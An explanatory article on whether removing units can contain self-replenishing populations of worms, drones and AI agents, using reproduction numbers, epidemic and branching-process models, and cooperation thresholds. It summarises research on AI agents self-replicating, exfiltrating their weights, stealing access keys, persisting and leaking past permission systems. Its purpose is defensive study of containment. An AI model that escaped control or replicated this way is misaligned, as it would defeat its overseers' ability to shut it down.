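# Containing AI and Robot Populations That Replace Their Own Losses

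## What is a self-replenishing population of machines?

A self-replenishing population of machines replaces the members it loses without any person deciding to replace them. The machines may be physical, like robots, or running programs, like computer worms and AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps by running commands, using websites and reading the results. Researchers have built small software populations of this kind since about 1980. The subject drew wider attention after 2023, when evaluators began to test whether AI systems could form such a population outside anyone's control.

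Suppose an operator finds ten unauthorized AI agents on a company's servers and shuts them all down. The next day, ten more are running. This could have happened in several ways. The operator may have missed an eleventh agent, which then copied itself. An authorized system may be launching helper agents that end up in the wrong place. A script may have restarted the same ten. Or an employee may be starting them by hand each morning, in which case the population is not self-replenishing and the company can address the problem by talking to the employee.

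A *unit* is one active member of the population, such as a running agent, an infected computer or a working robot. The *source* is whatever makes new units. *Production* is the number of new units the source adds in a given period, and *persistence* is how long units and their descendants last. Shutting agents down shortens persistence, but it changes production only if those agents were making new units.

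Removing units sooner reduces the population even if production continues. If a separate system launches ten agents a day and each survives for a day, about ten are running at any moment. If the operator learns to catch each one within an hour, the average falls below one. That can be enough for *containment*, which means keeping a population within a set limit of size, place or harm, even while new units keep appearing. Elimination also requires production to stop.

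### Where the new units come from

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another across a network. This is *self-replication*, because each working copy can make more copies that do the same. Whether the population grows or shrinks depends on the *reproduction number*, R, which is the average number of successors that one unit, here a copy of the worm, leaves over its lifetime. Cleaning an infected computer removes a unit and also prevents the infections it would have caused later. If cleaning is fast enough to hold R below 1, the population is *subcritical* and dies out unless new units arrive from outside. But because every copy can spread, a single infected computer that the cleaners miss may be enough to start the worm again.

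A population of machines can be self-replenishing even if none of its members can copy itself. For example, a drone population would qualify if an automated plant built a replacement whenever a drone stopped reporting. Shooting down the drones would not reduce the plant's output, because the source of new drones is the plant and the parts, power, machine tools and instructions it needs. An ordinary arms factory does not qualify because people place the orders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the US military's Replicator program as a plan to build and deploy thousands of autonomous drones, but despite its name, the program does not involve replication in the technical sense.

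A leak from a permitted population is harder to recognize. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a coding agent that may copy itself so that several copies can share a big job. Each new copy starts with the instructions and notes of the agent that made it, and may change both. A small fraction of the copies start spawning outside the authorized environment. Monitoring removes these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorized lineage eventually dies out. The expected number of unauthorized agents can still grow without limit, because the permitted population keeps growing and supplying new ones. Cadotte models this as a source–sink process, in which one population feeds another that would decline by itself.

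Here the source is the permitted population and whatever gap lets its members out. The monitoring team can meet its target for every lineage and still fall behind while the gap stays open, but the unauthorized agents decline under the same monitoring if the company closes it. The company has a reason to keep the permitted copies running because they do useful work, whereas a worm's victims have no reason to keep it running. Cadotte's result is a proof about a mathematical model, not a description of an actual incident. In it, "unauthorized" means only that a specified restriction on reproduction has failed. Whether these agents harm anyone is a separate question, which matters when an operator decides what limit containment should enforce.

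The most useful evidence for the operator with ten new agents is a record of what launched each one. If other unauthorized agents launched them, the population is reproducing. If permitted agents launched them, they leaked from a permitted system. If a deployment server that is not itself an agent launched them, the case resembles the factory. These cases can also combine, since agents that leak out of a permitted system may go on to copy themselves.

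### What counts as one more agent

To run, an AI agent needs a trained model, which in practice means the model's *weights*, the file of numbers that training produced. It also needs software, often called scaffolding, that passes the model's output to tools and feeds the results back in. Both need a computer powerful enough to run them. The agent must also keep its access to that computer, whether through money to rent it, a valid account or an undetected break-in.

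The agent doesn't have to hold all of this itself. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, the agent needs only an access key. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) lists three ways agents could secretly deploy more agents. They could steal access keys and use them to run additional agents. They could break into other people's computers and install an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the weights. Or they could copy their own weights out of the developer's systems and launch them on outside servers. The method affects what a defender can take away, because a company can cancel a stolen key but nobody can recall published weights.

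RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the problem along similar lines. It separately tests whether an agent can obtain its weights, deploy itself to new systems, acquire money or computing power, and persist on those systems for long periods without returning to human control.

Copying a file, starting a process and adding a working unit are three separate events, and only the last enlarges the population. A copied weights file does nothing by itself. A process may start and then crash, or run without the access it needs to act. Crawley and Tanaka count a new unit only when an additional AI system is active and able to help add more. Under their rule, moving an agent to another computer does not add a unit. A controlling program and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they behave as a single system, however many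 processes the computer lists. An AI system that is already running counts as a new unit if it joins the population, even though nothing was copied. The rule draws partly on research into *botnets*, networks of compromised devices under common control, where modelers distinguish a device that an attacker has broken into from one that has connected to the rest of the network.

Requiring a unit to help add others works for worms and self-copying agents, but it would exclude every drone the factory makes. When the population includes robots, "unit" therefore has to mean any active member.

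Restarting an agent does not enlarge the population. A script that restarts the same ten agents after every shutdown produces no new ones. The operator's problem in that case is persistence, which deleting the script solves.

Evaluators use different criteria for self-replication. *SOCK* (White and Alhetairshi, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, requires replication to produce a functioning, running copy, to persist, and to work across different computing environments. It grades replication and persistence on separate scales. Two groups can therefore both report that a model "self-replicated" and mean different things, and neither result alone shows that a population would replace its losses.

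### Origins

The distinction between a copied description and a working machine goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed a theory of self-reproducing automata in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Living things can reproduce without each generation becoming simpler, and von Neumann set out to show that a machine could too. This seemed difficult because a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another must apparently contain a complete description of its product as well as the means to build it, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

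*From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, describes a design with a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carries a coded description. The building unit reads the tape and makes whatever machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit coordinates the two. If the tape describes the whole assembly, the result is a second assembly with its own tape. The tape is used both as instructions and as text to copy, so the description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento describes a further step, in which the constructor builds the new machine in an inactive state and then sends a signal to start it. Copying the description, building the machine and switching it on are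 separate operations in this design, much as they are for an AI agent.

In an early version of the model, von Neumann assumed a practically unlimited supply of loose parts and put off the question of fuel. Those assumptions were reasonable in an argument about what is possible in principle, but they leave open whether such machines could keep up their numbers if parts were scarce and somebody was removing machines.

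Working programs followed in the 1970s. *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes Creeper, a demonstration program by B. Thomas at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman. Creeper moved through the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, running on one machine at a time. A later version by R. Tomlinson sometimes copied itself too, and a companion program, Reaper, moved through the network trying to find the copies and log them out.

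Shoch and Hupp's own worms, at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, are closer to the modern problem because they replaced their losses. Each worm consisted of segments on different idle computers, and in the simplest design every segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy. The segments exchanged regular status messages. When one stopped sending them for long enough, the others removed it from their lists, and one of them looked for a free computer and loaded the program onto it. Users could reclaim their machines at any time, and the worm would find others. A healthy worm that lost a segment therefore soon returned to its set size, as the ten agents did, and did not grow beyond it.

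One night the researchers left a small worm running and came back to find dozens of computers apparently crashed. They speculated that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines. Whenever someone restarted a computer's usual idle program, the worm soon loaded itself there, started to run and crashed. It then kept searching for another machine, copying files and starting processes all over the building without ever gaining a working segment. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, so the researchers could not stop them all by hand. They used an emergency escape they had built in, a special packet sent over the network, which stopped every running worm but left about 100 crashed computers to be explained.

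A worm of that period could follow only the procedures its programmers had written. Language models raised the possibility of software that finds its own way around an obstacle. The non-profit ARC Evals, now called METR, introduced a method for testing this in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The paper used the term *autonomous replication and adaptation*, or ARA, for the combined abilities to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges "in the wild". Its twelve pilot tasks covered steps in the process rather than the whole process at once. The tasks listed in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) include writing a new agent using OpenAI's programming interface, which concerns production in the terms above, and writing a script that starts the agent again whenever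 its virtual machine restarts, which concerns persistence.

*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, by a member of the group, then proposed ARA as a possible danger threshold but judged the risk from the agents tested by then to be low. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a variant that put more weight on exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving when no human steps in to stop the model.

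### The disputed claim

ARA describes what an individual agent can do, but Grey and Segerie use it to draw a conclusion about whole populations. They argue that once an AI system can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective, because copies could spread across the world's infrastructure and hide. In general terms, they claim that removing units cannot stop a self-replenishing population.

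Removing units can stop a population that replaces its own losses. The Xerox researchers stopped their worm by removing all its units at once, which was possible because every running segment obeyed the same packet. A worm that obeys no one still dies out if people clean computers fast enough to keep R below 1 and nobody reintroduces it. Crawley and Tanaka point out that even when agents can copy themselves, their population grows only if additions outpace losses.

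The claim is much stronger where the source of new units survives the removals. Shooting down drones does not close the factory that makes them, and deleting stray agents does not fix the system they escaped from. Even then, fast removal may keep the number of active units below an acceptable limit. In the operator's case, the claim holds if a permitted system launched the ten agents and is still launching more, but it fails if the agents were copying themselves and the next shutdown stops them all.

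## When does removing units fail to shrink the population?

Removing units fails to shrink a population when new units appear at least as fast as old ones disappear. Simple arithmetic shows how fast removal has to be, and what it can still achieve when a separate source makes the units.

### Gains and losses

Suppose that in each period, every unit in a self-copying population makes g new units on average, and the population loses a share m of its existing units. N units then become N(1 + g − m), so the population shrinks only if m is greater than g. If g = 0.3 and m = 0.2, 1,000 agents become 1,100, so a defender who removed 200 of them slowed the growth but did not reverse it. If m = 0.4 instead, the 1,000 agents become 900.

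Crawley and Tanaka split the gains into the probability that an attempt to add units succeeds and the average number of units that a success adds. The population grows if the success probability exceeds the share of the population lost during one attempt divided by the number of units a success adds. If a success adds two units and defenders remove a tenth of the population during each attempt, the population grows when more than 5% of attempts succeed. If defenders remove a fifth, more than 10% must succeed. A population of agents that succeed 8% of the time would therefore grow in the first case and shrink in the second, so testing an agent alone cannot show whether its population will grow.

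This condition doesn't depend on the size of the population. Ten agents and 10,000 agents grow by the same percentage if defenders keep removing the same share, the agents have enough computers and accounts, and they work independently. The next section covers cooperation between units, which can make size matter.

### How many successors must removal prevent?

If every unit faces the same chance m of removal each period, it lasts 1/m periods on average and leaves g/m successors. That ratio is the reproduction number, R, so R is below 1 exactly when m is greater than g.

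R also determines what further share of successors a defender must prevent to shrink the population. If each unit would leave four successors and the defender prevents a fraction f of them, each unit leaves 4(1 − f), which is below 1 only if f is more than three quarters. In general, the defender must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of successors, which is half at R = 2, 75% at R = 4 and 90% at R = 10.

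The fraction refers to successors prevented, which can differ greatly from the fraction of units removed. A team could shut down every agent it finds and still prevent no successors if each agent had already launched its four. When agents launch successors at a steady rate, preventing 75% of successors means cutting the average agent's life by 75%. When agents launch most of their successors in the first few minutes, the team has to remove them within minutes.

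*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) applies the same threshold to a permission system. Each simulated agent makes b requests to launch another agent, and the software that runs it approves each request independently with probability p. An agent therefore leaves bp successors on average, and the population stays contained only if the approval rate is no higher than 1/b. For agents that make eight requests each, the limit is 12.5%. None of the simulated populations reached 100,000 agents when 11.3% of requests were approved, but 21% of them did when 13.8% were approved, even though the system still refused about 86% of requests.

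An operator can't tell from a long list of refusals whether the population is under control. The operator also has to know how many requests each agent makes. If agents respond to refusals by asking 16 times instead of eight, the safe approval rate falls to 6.25%. Takashita concludes that "below the threshold, denial is unnecessary; above it, denial is insufficient." The first half goes too far, because refusals keep the approval rate below the threshold.

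### What a single large removal achieves

Suppose a population doubles every two days, and a defender removes 90% of it in one sweep, then stops. The surviving tenth needs about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days, to regrow to the old size. If the defender removes 99%, regrowth takes about 13.3 days. The recovery time is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/s), where s is the share that survives. Each further tenfold reduction in survivors adds another 6.6 days, although the last 1% will usually be harder to find than the first 90%.

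How long a cull delays a population's growth therefore depends on how fast the population grows. Serazzi and Zanero give doubling times of about 37 minutes for the Code Red worm of 2001 and about 8.5 seconds for the Slammer worm of 2003 in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*. At those speeds, a 90% cull would have set Code Red back by two hours and Slammer by 28 seconds.

When a defender culls a population repeatedly, the removal rate depends as much on how often the culls happen as on the share each one removes. A population that doubles every two days grows about 11.3-fold in a week, so removing 90% of it every week leaves it 13% larger after each round. In six days it grows only eightfold, so removing 90% every six days leaves it 20% smaller after each round.

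These delays assume exponential growth, which is not guaranteed. In the models White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe in *Computer Viruses*, a virus may spread much more slowly, even at a roughly constant rate, when people exchange software mainly within small groups. The effect of a cull can then last longer than the doubling formula implies. They also describe an accidental cull in March 1992, when a news scare led people around the world to check their PCs within a few days. Reported virus incidents dropped for a few months and then rose again.

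### Can the last few survivors die out by chance?

The cull formula allows fractions of a unit, but real populations consist of whole units, and a few survivors may all fail by chance before they leave successors. The standard way to calculate the odds of this is a branching process, a model in which each unit independently leaves a random number of successors.

Suppose that number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent chance events, with an average of R = 2. A unit then leaves no successors at all with probability e^(−2), or about 0.135. Its line also ends if it leaves some successors and every one of their lines ends. If s is the probability that one unit's line eventually dies out, a unit with k successors loses them all with probability s^k. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

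s = e^(2(s − 1)),

and the smallest solution is about 0.20.

One survivor's line thus has a 20.3% chance of dying out without further help from the defender. For ten independent survivors, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.203 to the tenth power, or roughly one in 8 million. Of the lines that die out, two thirds do so in the first generation, and a line that is still alive after four generations has only about a 0.5% chance of dying out later. A defender who wants to benefit from chance therefore has to act while there are very few survivors.

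Lowering R improves these odds considerably. If continued removal holds R at 1.1 instead of 2, a single survivor's line dies out with probability 0.82, and ten survivors' lines all die out with probability 0.14. Below R = 1, extinction is eventually certain, but a defender who gets R only just below 1 may have to keep up the effort for a long time. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models the spread of malicious saved skills among coding agents that write new skills from old ones, shows that the probability that anything is left after t generations is at most the starting number multiplied by R^t. Starting from 1,000 units, that bound falls below 1% after 17 generations if R = 0.5, but only after about 110 generations if R = 0.9.

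A small population's odds of escape depend on how much the number of successors varies between agents, as well as on the average. In Takashita's simulations, agents that made two requests with a 75% approval rate and agents that made eight with an 18.8% approval rate both left 1.5 successors on average. The first group escaped in 89% of runs and the second in 65%. When each agent makes many requests that mostly fail, more agents leave no successors.

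All of these figures also assume that the survivors' fates are independent. If ten agents ran on one stolen access key, its owner could stop them all by cancelling it, so they might be no harder to eliminate than one.

### Cleaning a computer and protecting it

The calculations so far are for a population with unlimited room to grow. But a computer worm or virus needs *hosts*, computers it can run on, and what happens to a host after it is cleaned matters a great deal.

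Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, researchers at IBM, published one of the first epidemic models of computer viruses in 1991. In it, each infected host can infect the hosts it is connected to, and each has some chance per day of being cleaned. A cleaned host goes back to the uninfected pool, where the virus can reach it again. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, restate the equation for the number of infected hosts, I:

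dI/dt = βkI(1 − I/N) − δI.

Here N is the total number of hosts, k is the average number of connections per host, β is the rate of infection along one connection and δ is the rate of cleaning. The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of hosts still uninfected. While nearly all hosts are uninfected, an infected host infects R = βk/δ others before someone cleans it.

If R is above 1, infections rise until they level off at N(1 − 1/R), which is 75% of all hosts when R = 4. The number of infections stays level only if each infected host infects exactly one other. When R = 4, a host would infect four others in a clean network, but it infects only one if three quarters of its attempts reach hosts that already have the virus.

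Cleaning continues throughout this equilibrium. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and R is 4 when an infection lasts ten days on average. The table shows what the model predicts if the company cleans faster and changes nothing else.

| Average time to clean a computer | R | Computers infected at equilibrium | Computers cleaned per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 | 750 | 75 |
| 5 days | 2 | 500 | 100 |
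| 3.3 days | 1.33 | 250 | 75 |
| 2.5 days or less | 1 or below | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that the number of computers cleaned each day is a poor measure of how many are infected. A company that cleans 75 a day may have 750 infected or 250. Doubling the cleaning speed increases the daily workload because it frees more computers for the virus to infect again. Past a certain speed the workload falls, and at four times the original speed the infection dies out.

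A one-time cull has little lasting effect at this equilibrium. If the company cleans 90% of the 750 infected computers in a single day and then goes back to its ten-day routine, infections in the model return to 90% of their old level in about 15 days.

Patching changes the model because a patched host can't be reinfected. Epidemiologists call the model with reinfection SIS (susceptible, infected, susceptible) and the one with lasting immunity SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered). Serazzi and Zanero argue that SIR often fits better once a patch or an antivirus signature exists. The Code Red worm, for example, lived only in a computer's memory, so restarting the machine removed it, but the machine could catch it again minutes later unless it had been patched.

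With lasting immunity an outbreak must end, since each infection leaves one fewer host to infect, but it can still infect most hosts first. At R = 4, if hosts become immune only after infection, the standard equation for the final size of an SIR outbreak gives 98% of hosts infected at some point. Protecting hosts before the worm arrives helps much more. If more than 75% are immune from the start, each infected host infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak cannot take off. The critical fraction 1 − 1/R therefore applies to hosts protected as well as to successors prevented, and a defender can reach it by either method or a combination of the two.

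Hosts in real networks differ in how many connections they have, but the Kephart–White equation treats them as about equally connected. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a threshold that applies to any network. An infection dies out quickly if β/δ is below one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, the table that records which hosts are connected. In a network with one central server and 100 computers connected only to it, the average host has about two connections, so the older model puts the threshold near 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 10, which puts the threshold at 0.1. A defender who relied on the average would expect an infection with β/δ = 0.2 to die out, but the server could keep catching it and passing it on. Protecting the server would stop the infection from spreading between the other computers, because every route between them goes through the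 server.

### Units that arrive from outside

In the models above, a population that reaches zero stays there. This is no longer true if something outside the population keeps supplying units. Cadotte writes the number of unauthorized units in the next generation as

U(t+1) = bU(t) + F,

where b is the average number of unauthorized successors each unit leaves and F is the number of new arrivals. If a unit can itself survive into the next generation, it counts toward b too. With b below 1, every lineage dies out eventually.

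The population loses (1 − b)U units in each generation and settles at F/(1 − b), where the F arrivals replace that loss. With F = 10 and b = 0.5, the steady level is 20. Starting from zero, the count goes 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and approaches 20. If the defender removes every unit at once, the count follows the same path again and is back above 17 within three generations, so even complete removal gains only a short delay.

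Improving removal reduces the population most when removal is poor. Lowering b from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the steady level from 100 to 20. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0, so that no unit leaves a successor or lasts into the next generation, cuts the level only from 20 to 10, and those ten are the new arrivals. Halving F halves the steady level whatever the value of b.

The floor of ten depends on counting once per generation. The average number active at any moment can be lower if defenders remove new units between counts, as with the stray agents caught within an hour. In continuous time, that average equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average lifetime. Even a low average leaves a serious risk if one agent can do major damage in its first hour.

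PCs in large companies were an early example of this. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White tracked virus incidents in a stable group of companies that used antivirus software and reported infections centrally. They counted each arrival of a virus from outside, plus all the infections that followed, as one incident. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs when the companies were first introducing these measures and 1.6 PCs in 1991. Large incidents were so rare that Kephart and White judged the companies to be below the epidemic threshold, meaning that no virus could have sustained itself inside them. But new incidents kept occurring, and the number per quarter was rising.

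In Cadotte's terms, the companies had lowered b while F was growing. If every incident had begun with one infected PC, its average size would be 1/(1 − b), and the drop from 3.4 to 1.6 would correspond to a fall in b from about 0.7 to 0.4. This conversion is rough because Kephart and White also counted incidents in which someone caught an infected diskette before it reached any PC. They recommended rules about outside software and diskettes to reduce arrivals, and quick detection to limit the spread after an arrival.

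### When the source grows

The inflow may also increase over time, as it does when agents leak from a growing permitted population. In Cadotte's model of that case, the permitted population multiplies by a factor a in each generation, and each permitted unit produces c unauthorized ones on average. Writing H for the permitted population,

H(t+1) = aH(t) and U(t+1) = bU(t) + cH(t).

If a is above 1 and b is below 1, the solution is

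U(t) = U(0)b^t + cH(0)(a^t − b^t)/(a − b).

The first term describes the descendants of any unauthorized units that existed at the start, and the second describes everything that has leaked out since. As t grows, b^t approaches 0 and the a^t term dominates, so the unauthorized population eventually grows at the same rate as the permitted one. This happens for any b below 1, including 0.

The table compares b = 0.5 with b = 0 for a permitted population that starts at 1,000 agents and grows by 10% per generation. The leak is one unauthorized agent per 100 permitted ones, and there are no unauthorized agents at the start. The last column adds up the unauthorized agents present in each generation when b = 0.5, so an agent present for three generations counts three times.

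| Generation | Permitted agents | Unauthorized, b = 0.5 | Unauthorized, b = 0 | Cumulative total, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,611 | 26 | 15 | 96 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 43 | 24 | 276 |
| 20 | 6,727 | 112 | 61 | 1,033 |
| 50 | 117,391 | 1,957 | 1,067 | 21,322 |

Between generations 20 and 50, the unauthorized population grows more than 17-fold, although each member leaves only half a successor on average. Removing every unauthorized agent before it leaves any successors would lower the count by 45% but would not change the growth rate. To hold the count steady by reducing the leak, the operator would have to cut c by about 9% every generation for as long as the permitted population keeps growing.

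After the early generations, unauthorized agents remain about 1.7% of the permitted number, but their count grows exponentially. An operator who tracks only the percentage would not see this growth. The right measure depends on the harm, and the count matters if each escaped agent can attack someone.

The phrase "without limit" applies to the model, in which the permitted population never stops growing. Actual operators run out of computers, money or useful work. If the permitted population in this example levelled off at 10,000 agents, the unauthorized population would level off at 200. The result is best read as a claim about growth rates. While the permitted population is growing, better removal keeps the unauthorized population smaller than it would otherwise be but does not lower its growth rate.

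These models, which statisticians call branching processes with immigration, are older than their application to AI agents. Cadotte cites a 2017 paper by Hyrien and colleagues, which showed that expected numbers can grow if immigration rises exponentially, even in a population that would die out by itself. By 2018, Burden and Wei had a model in which one type of individual produces another through mutation. In 2006, Serra studied a type that was dying out but occasionally produced a mutant able to grow in number. Each unauthorized unit is another chance for such a variant to appear, a risk that the run above leaves out.

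### Counting harm over time

A population that stays small can still do a lot of damage if it lasts, so Cadotte also adds up the number of unauthorized units over all generations. Each arrival contributes one unit in its first generation, b in the next, b² in the one after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − b). If F(t) is the number of arrivals in generation t, the cumulative total is

(U(0) + F(0) + F(1) + F(2) + …)/(1 − b).

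If b is 0.5 and ten units arrive in each of 30 generations before the operator closes the source, the total is 600. Half of that is the arrivals themselves, and the rest comes from their later survival and descendants.

The cumulative total is finite only if the arrivals add up to a finite number, which they may not do even if they dwindle. If ten units arrive in the first generation, five in the second, 3.3 in the third and so on, the active population shrinks toward zero, but the cumulative total has no upper limit. It grows slowly, though. With b = 0.5, it reaches only about 150 after 1,000 generations and 290 after a million. A constant inflow of ten units per generation would instead produce a total of nearly 20,000 in the first 1,000 generations.

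The formula gives an average, and individual runs can turn out far worse. It also counts units, so using the total to measure damage assumes that every unit does the same damage in every generation. That assumption would be wrong if the first escaped agent could steal something that later agents could not steal again.

### When removal alone is enough

Removal alone shrinks the population if it is fast enough to hold R below 1. A defender has little time to reach that speed. In Takashita's simulations, populations with R = 3 that escaped took a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents. Tolerating a population ten times larger would give the defender only about two more generations.

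Removal can also work because there are few units. One or two survivors may die out by chance, but more often a small population helps because defenders can remove only a limited number of units at a time. Suppose a team can shut down 100 agents a day and the agents multiply by 20% a day. The team can shrink a population below 500, but one above 500 keeps growing. If there are 450 agents, a one-day delay lets them reach 540, which is too many for the team to shrink.

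A shortage of hosts also helps, although it only stops the population from growing and doesn't shrink it. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. It then had almost nowhere left to spread, but it was still running on tens of thousands of machines. Once growth has stopped, removal can eliminate the population if cleaned hosts stay protected. A limit on launches can create the shortage deliberately. Takashita found that a population with R = 2, which escaped in 90% of runs without a limit, never reached 100,000 agents when the system allowed 4,096 launches in total. This is guaranteed because 4,096 launches can't produce 100,000 agents, but it holds only if every launch passes through the system that counts them.

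Removal can shrink the population quickly once someone closes the outside source. In the run above, if the operator closes the leak after generation 20, the 112 unauthorized agents fall to fewer than one within seven generations. This depends on b being below 1. If the escaped agents leave more than one successor each, their population will keep growing even after the source is closed.

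## How do cooperation and inherited differences between units change the outcome?

The growth condition in the last section assumes that agents work alone and are all alike. If agents help each other, a large population may grow where a small one would die out. If some agents are harder to find than others and pass that trait on to their successors, removal can leave a population that is harder to remove.

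### How cooperation creates a population threshold

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in groups than alone. In some species, members depend on each other so much that a population shrinks if it is below a certain size, called the *population threshold*, and grows if it is above it. Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*.

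Crawley and Tanaka apply the idea to AI agents that try to break into computers and launch more agents there. In the cooperative version of their model, all N agents work on one attempt together. A success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and the population loses a share μ of its members during each attempt. It therefore grows if

p(N) > μ/κ,

where p(N) is the probability that N agents succeed together. Independent agents face the same hurdle, loss divided by gain, but here the success rate rises with N.

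To estimate how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the number of paths to check, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved, and that agents share out the search without repeating each other's work. This gives

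p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of N₀ agents in a test. The exponent β is the *collaboration gain*: each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). If p* = μ/κ is the success rate the population needs, the critical size is

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − p*)]^(1/β).

In the worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. The bracketed term is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 (about 28.6) gives 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives about 463 agents. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the population loses 10% of its members per attempt and that a success adds one agent for every two in the population.

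| Agents | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

A developer who tested 16 of these agents would correctly conclude that they could not sustain themselves, but a population of 1,000 would grow. Developers already run populations far larger than the ones they test. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover at most 16 agents.

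In this example, cutting the population from 1,000 agents to 400 also takes it below the threshold, so the same routine removal that could not contain 1,000 agents now shrinks the population. If agents work independently, the same cut only delays their return. The population shrinks slowly at first, taking about 124 attempts on average to fall from 400 to 200, compared with 26 to fall from 100 to 50.

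The population can also change in large jumps that these averages don't show. The 400 agents have about a 20% chance of succeeding on their next attempt, and success would bring them to 560, back above the threshold. A defender therefore needs to push the population well below 463.

Faster routine removal may work without any cull. If losses rise from 10% to 12.5% per attempt, the population needs a success rate of 25%, and the threshold for growth rises from 463 to about 2,930. A population of 1,000 that was growing would then shrink. Better agents lower the threshold. If a new model let 16 agents succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%, and losses stayed at 10%, the threshold would fall from 463 to about 244.

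### Can developers find the threshold before they cross it?

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Crawley and Tanaka propose *ecological red teaming*, which would test whether a population of agents can enlarge itself. Testers would measure how often groups of different sizes succeed at hacking or at copying out their own weights. They would also estimate how many new agents the captured computers could run and how fast defenders would shut unauthorized agents down. Crawley and Tanaka also propose *population pacing*, which means raising the number of agents gradually, staying below the estimated threshold, and repeating the estimate for every new generation of models.

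The estimate may be very imprecise, because β enters the formula through the exponent 1/β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working exploit for a known software flaw. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on the agents' reasoning effort. In the worked example, those values would put the threshold from about 1,780 agents down to 88. Each fit uses three data points, and the benchmark does not test whether agents can add more agents. Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the data do not contradict the formula, and they say the model does not establish whether any current population is near a threshold.

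The result also depends on how much useful work a larger group does. Crawley and Tanaka recalculated the example under other assumptions:

| How the group's useful work changes with its size | Population sizes that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the number of agents | Above 463 |
| Rises more slowly, as N^0.72 | Above 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between 761 and 2,610 |

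If work levels off as in the third row, no population grows, whatever its size, unless β is above about 0.026. In the last row, a population that starts above 761 settles at 2,610. If a defender culled it to 1,000, it would grow back, while a cull to 700 would start a decline. That case requires congestion the agents can't avoid. If they could leave some members idle or split into separate groups, the work would level off instead of falling.

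Another assumption is that each success adds agents in proportion to the existing population. This is reasonable if a break-in opens a large network where every agent can launch copies, but not if agents steal a single access key that can run eight more agents, however many helped to steal it. If each success added only eight agents, a population of 463 would gain an average of 1.6 agents per attempt and lose 46. Larger groups would still succeed more often, but this would not lead to runaway growth.

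The model also leaves out shortages and holds the loss rate constant. In practice, a growing population may run out of computers and accounts, which would stop its growth. It may also become easier to notice, which would raise its loss rate. But defenders may be unable to keep up with a large population. The earlier example of a team that could shut down only 100 agents a day had a threshold of 500 even though those agents did not cooperate. Evidence of a threshold would therefore not show that cooperation caused it.

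### Safe alone, unsafe together

Different kinds of agents can also support each other. In a model by Cadotte, one lineage might supply the access credentials that another needs, while the second supplies computing power. Each lineage shrinks by 25% per generation on its own, but leaves more successors when the other is common. If the model's units stand for thousands of agents, a lineage multiplies in each generation by

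0.75 + 0.75x/(1,000 + x),

where x is the number of agents in the other lineage. The multiplier passes 1 when x is above 500. A lineage of 1,000 agents on its own falls to about 13 after 15 generations. Two lineages that start with 1,000 each reach a combined total of about 128,000 in the same time.

Cadotte also simulated individual agents that reproduced at random, starting with 256 per lineage. After 12 generations, a lineage alone had about eight members left on average. When two lineages could help each other, each had about 5,000, and both grew in all 32 runs. When they were together but couldn't help each other, they declined as before, so the growth came from the help and not merely from having more agents.

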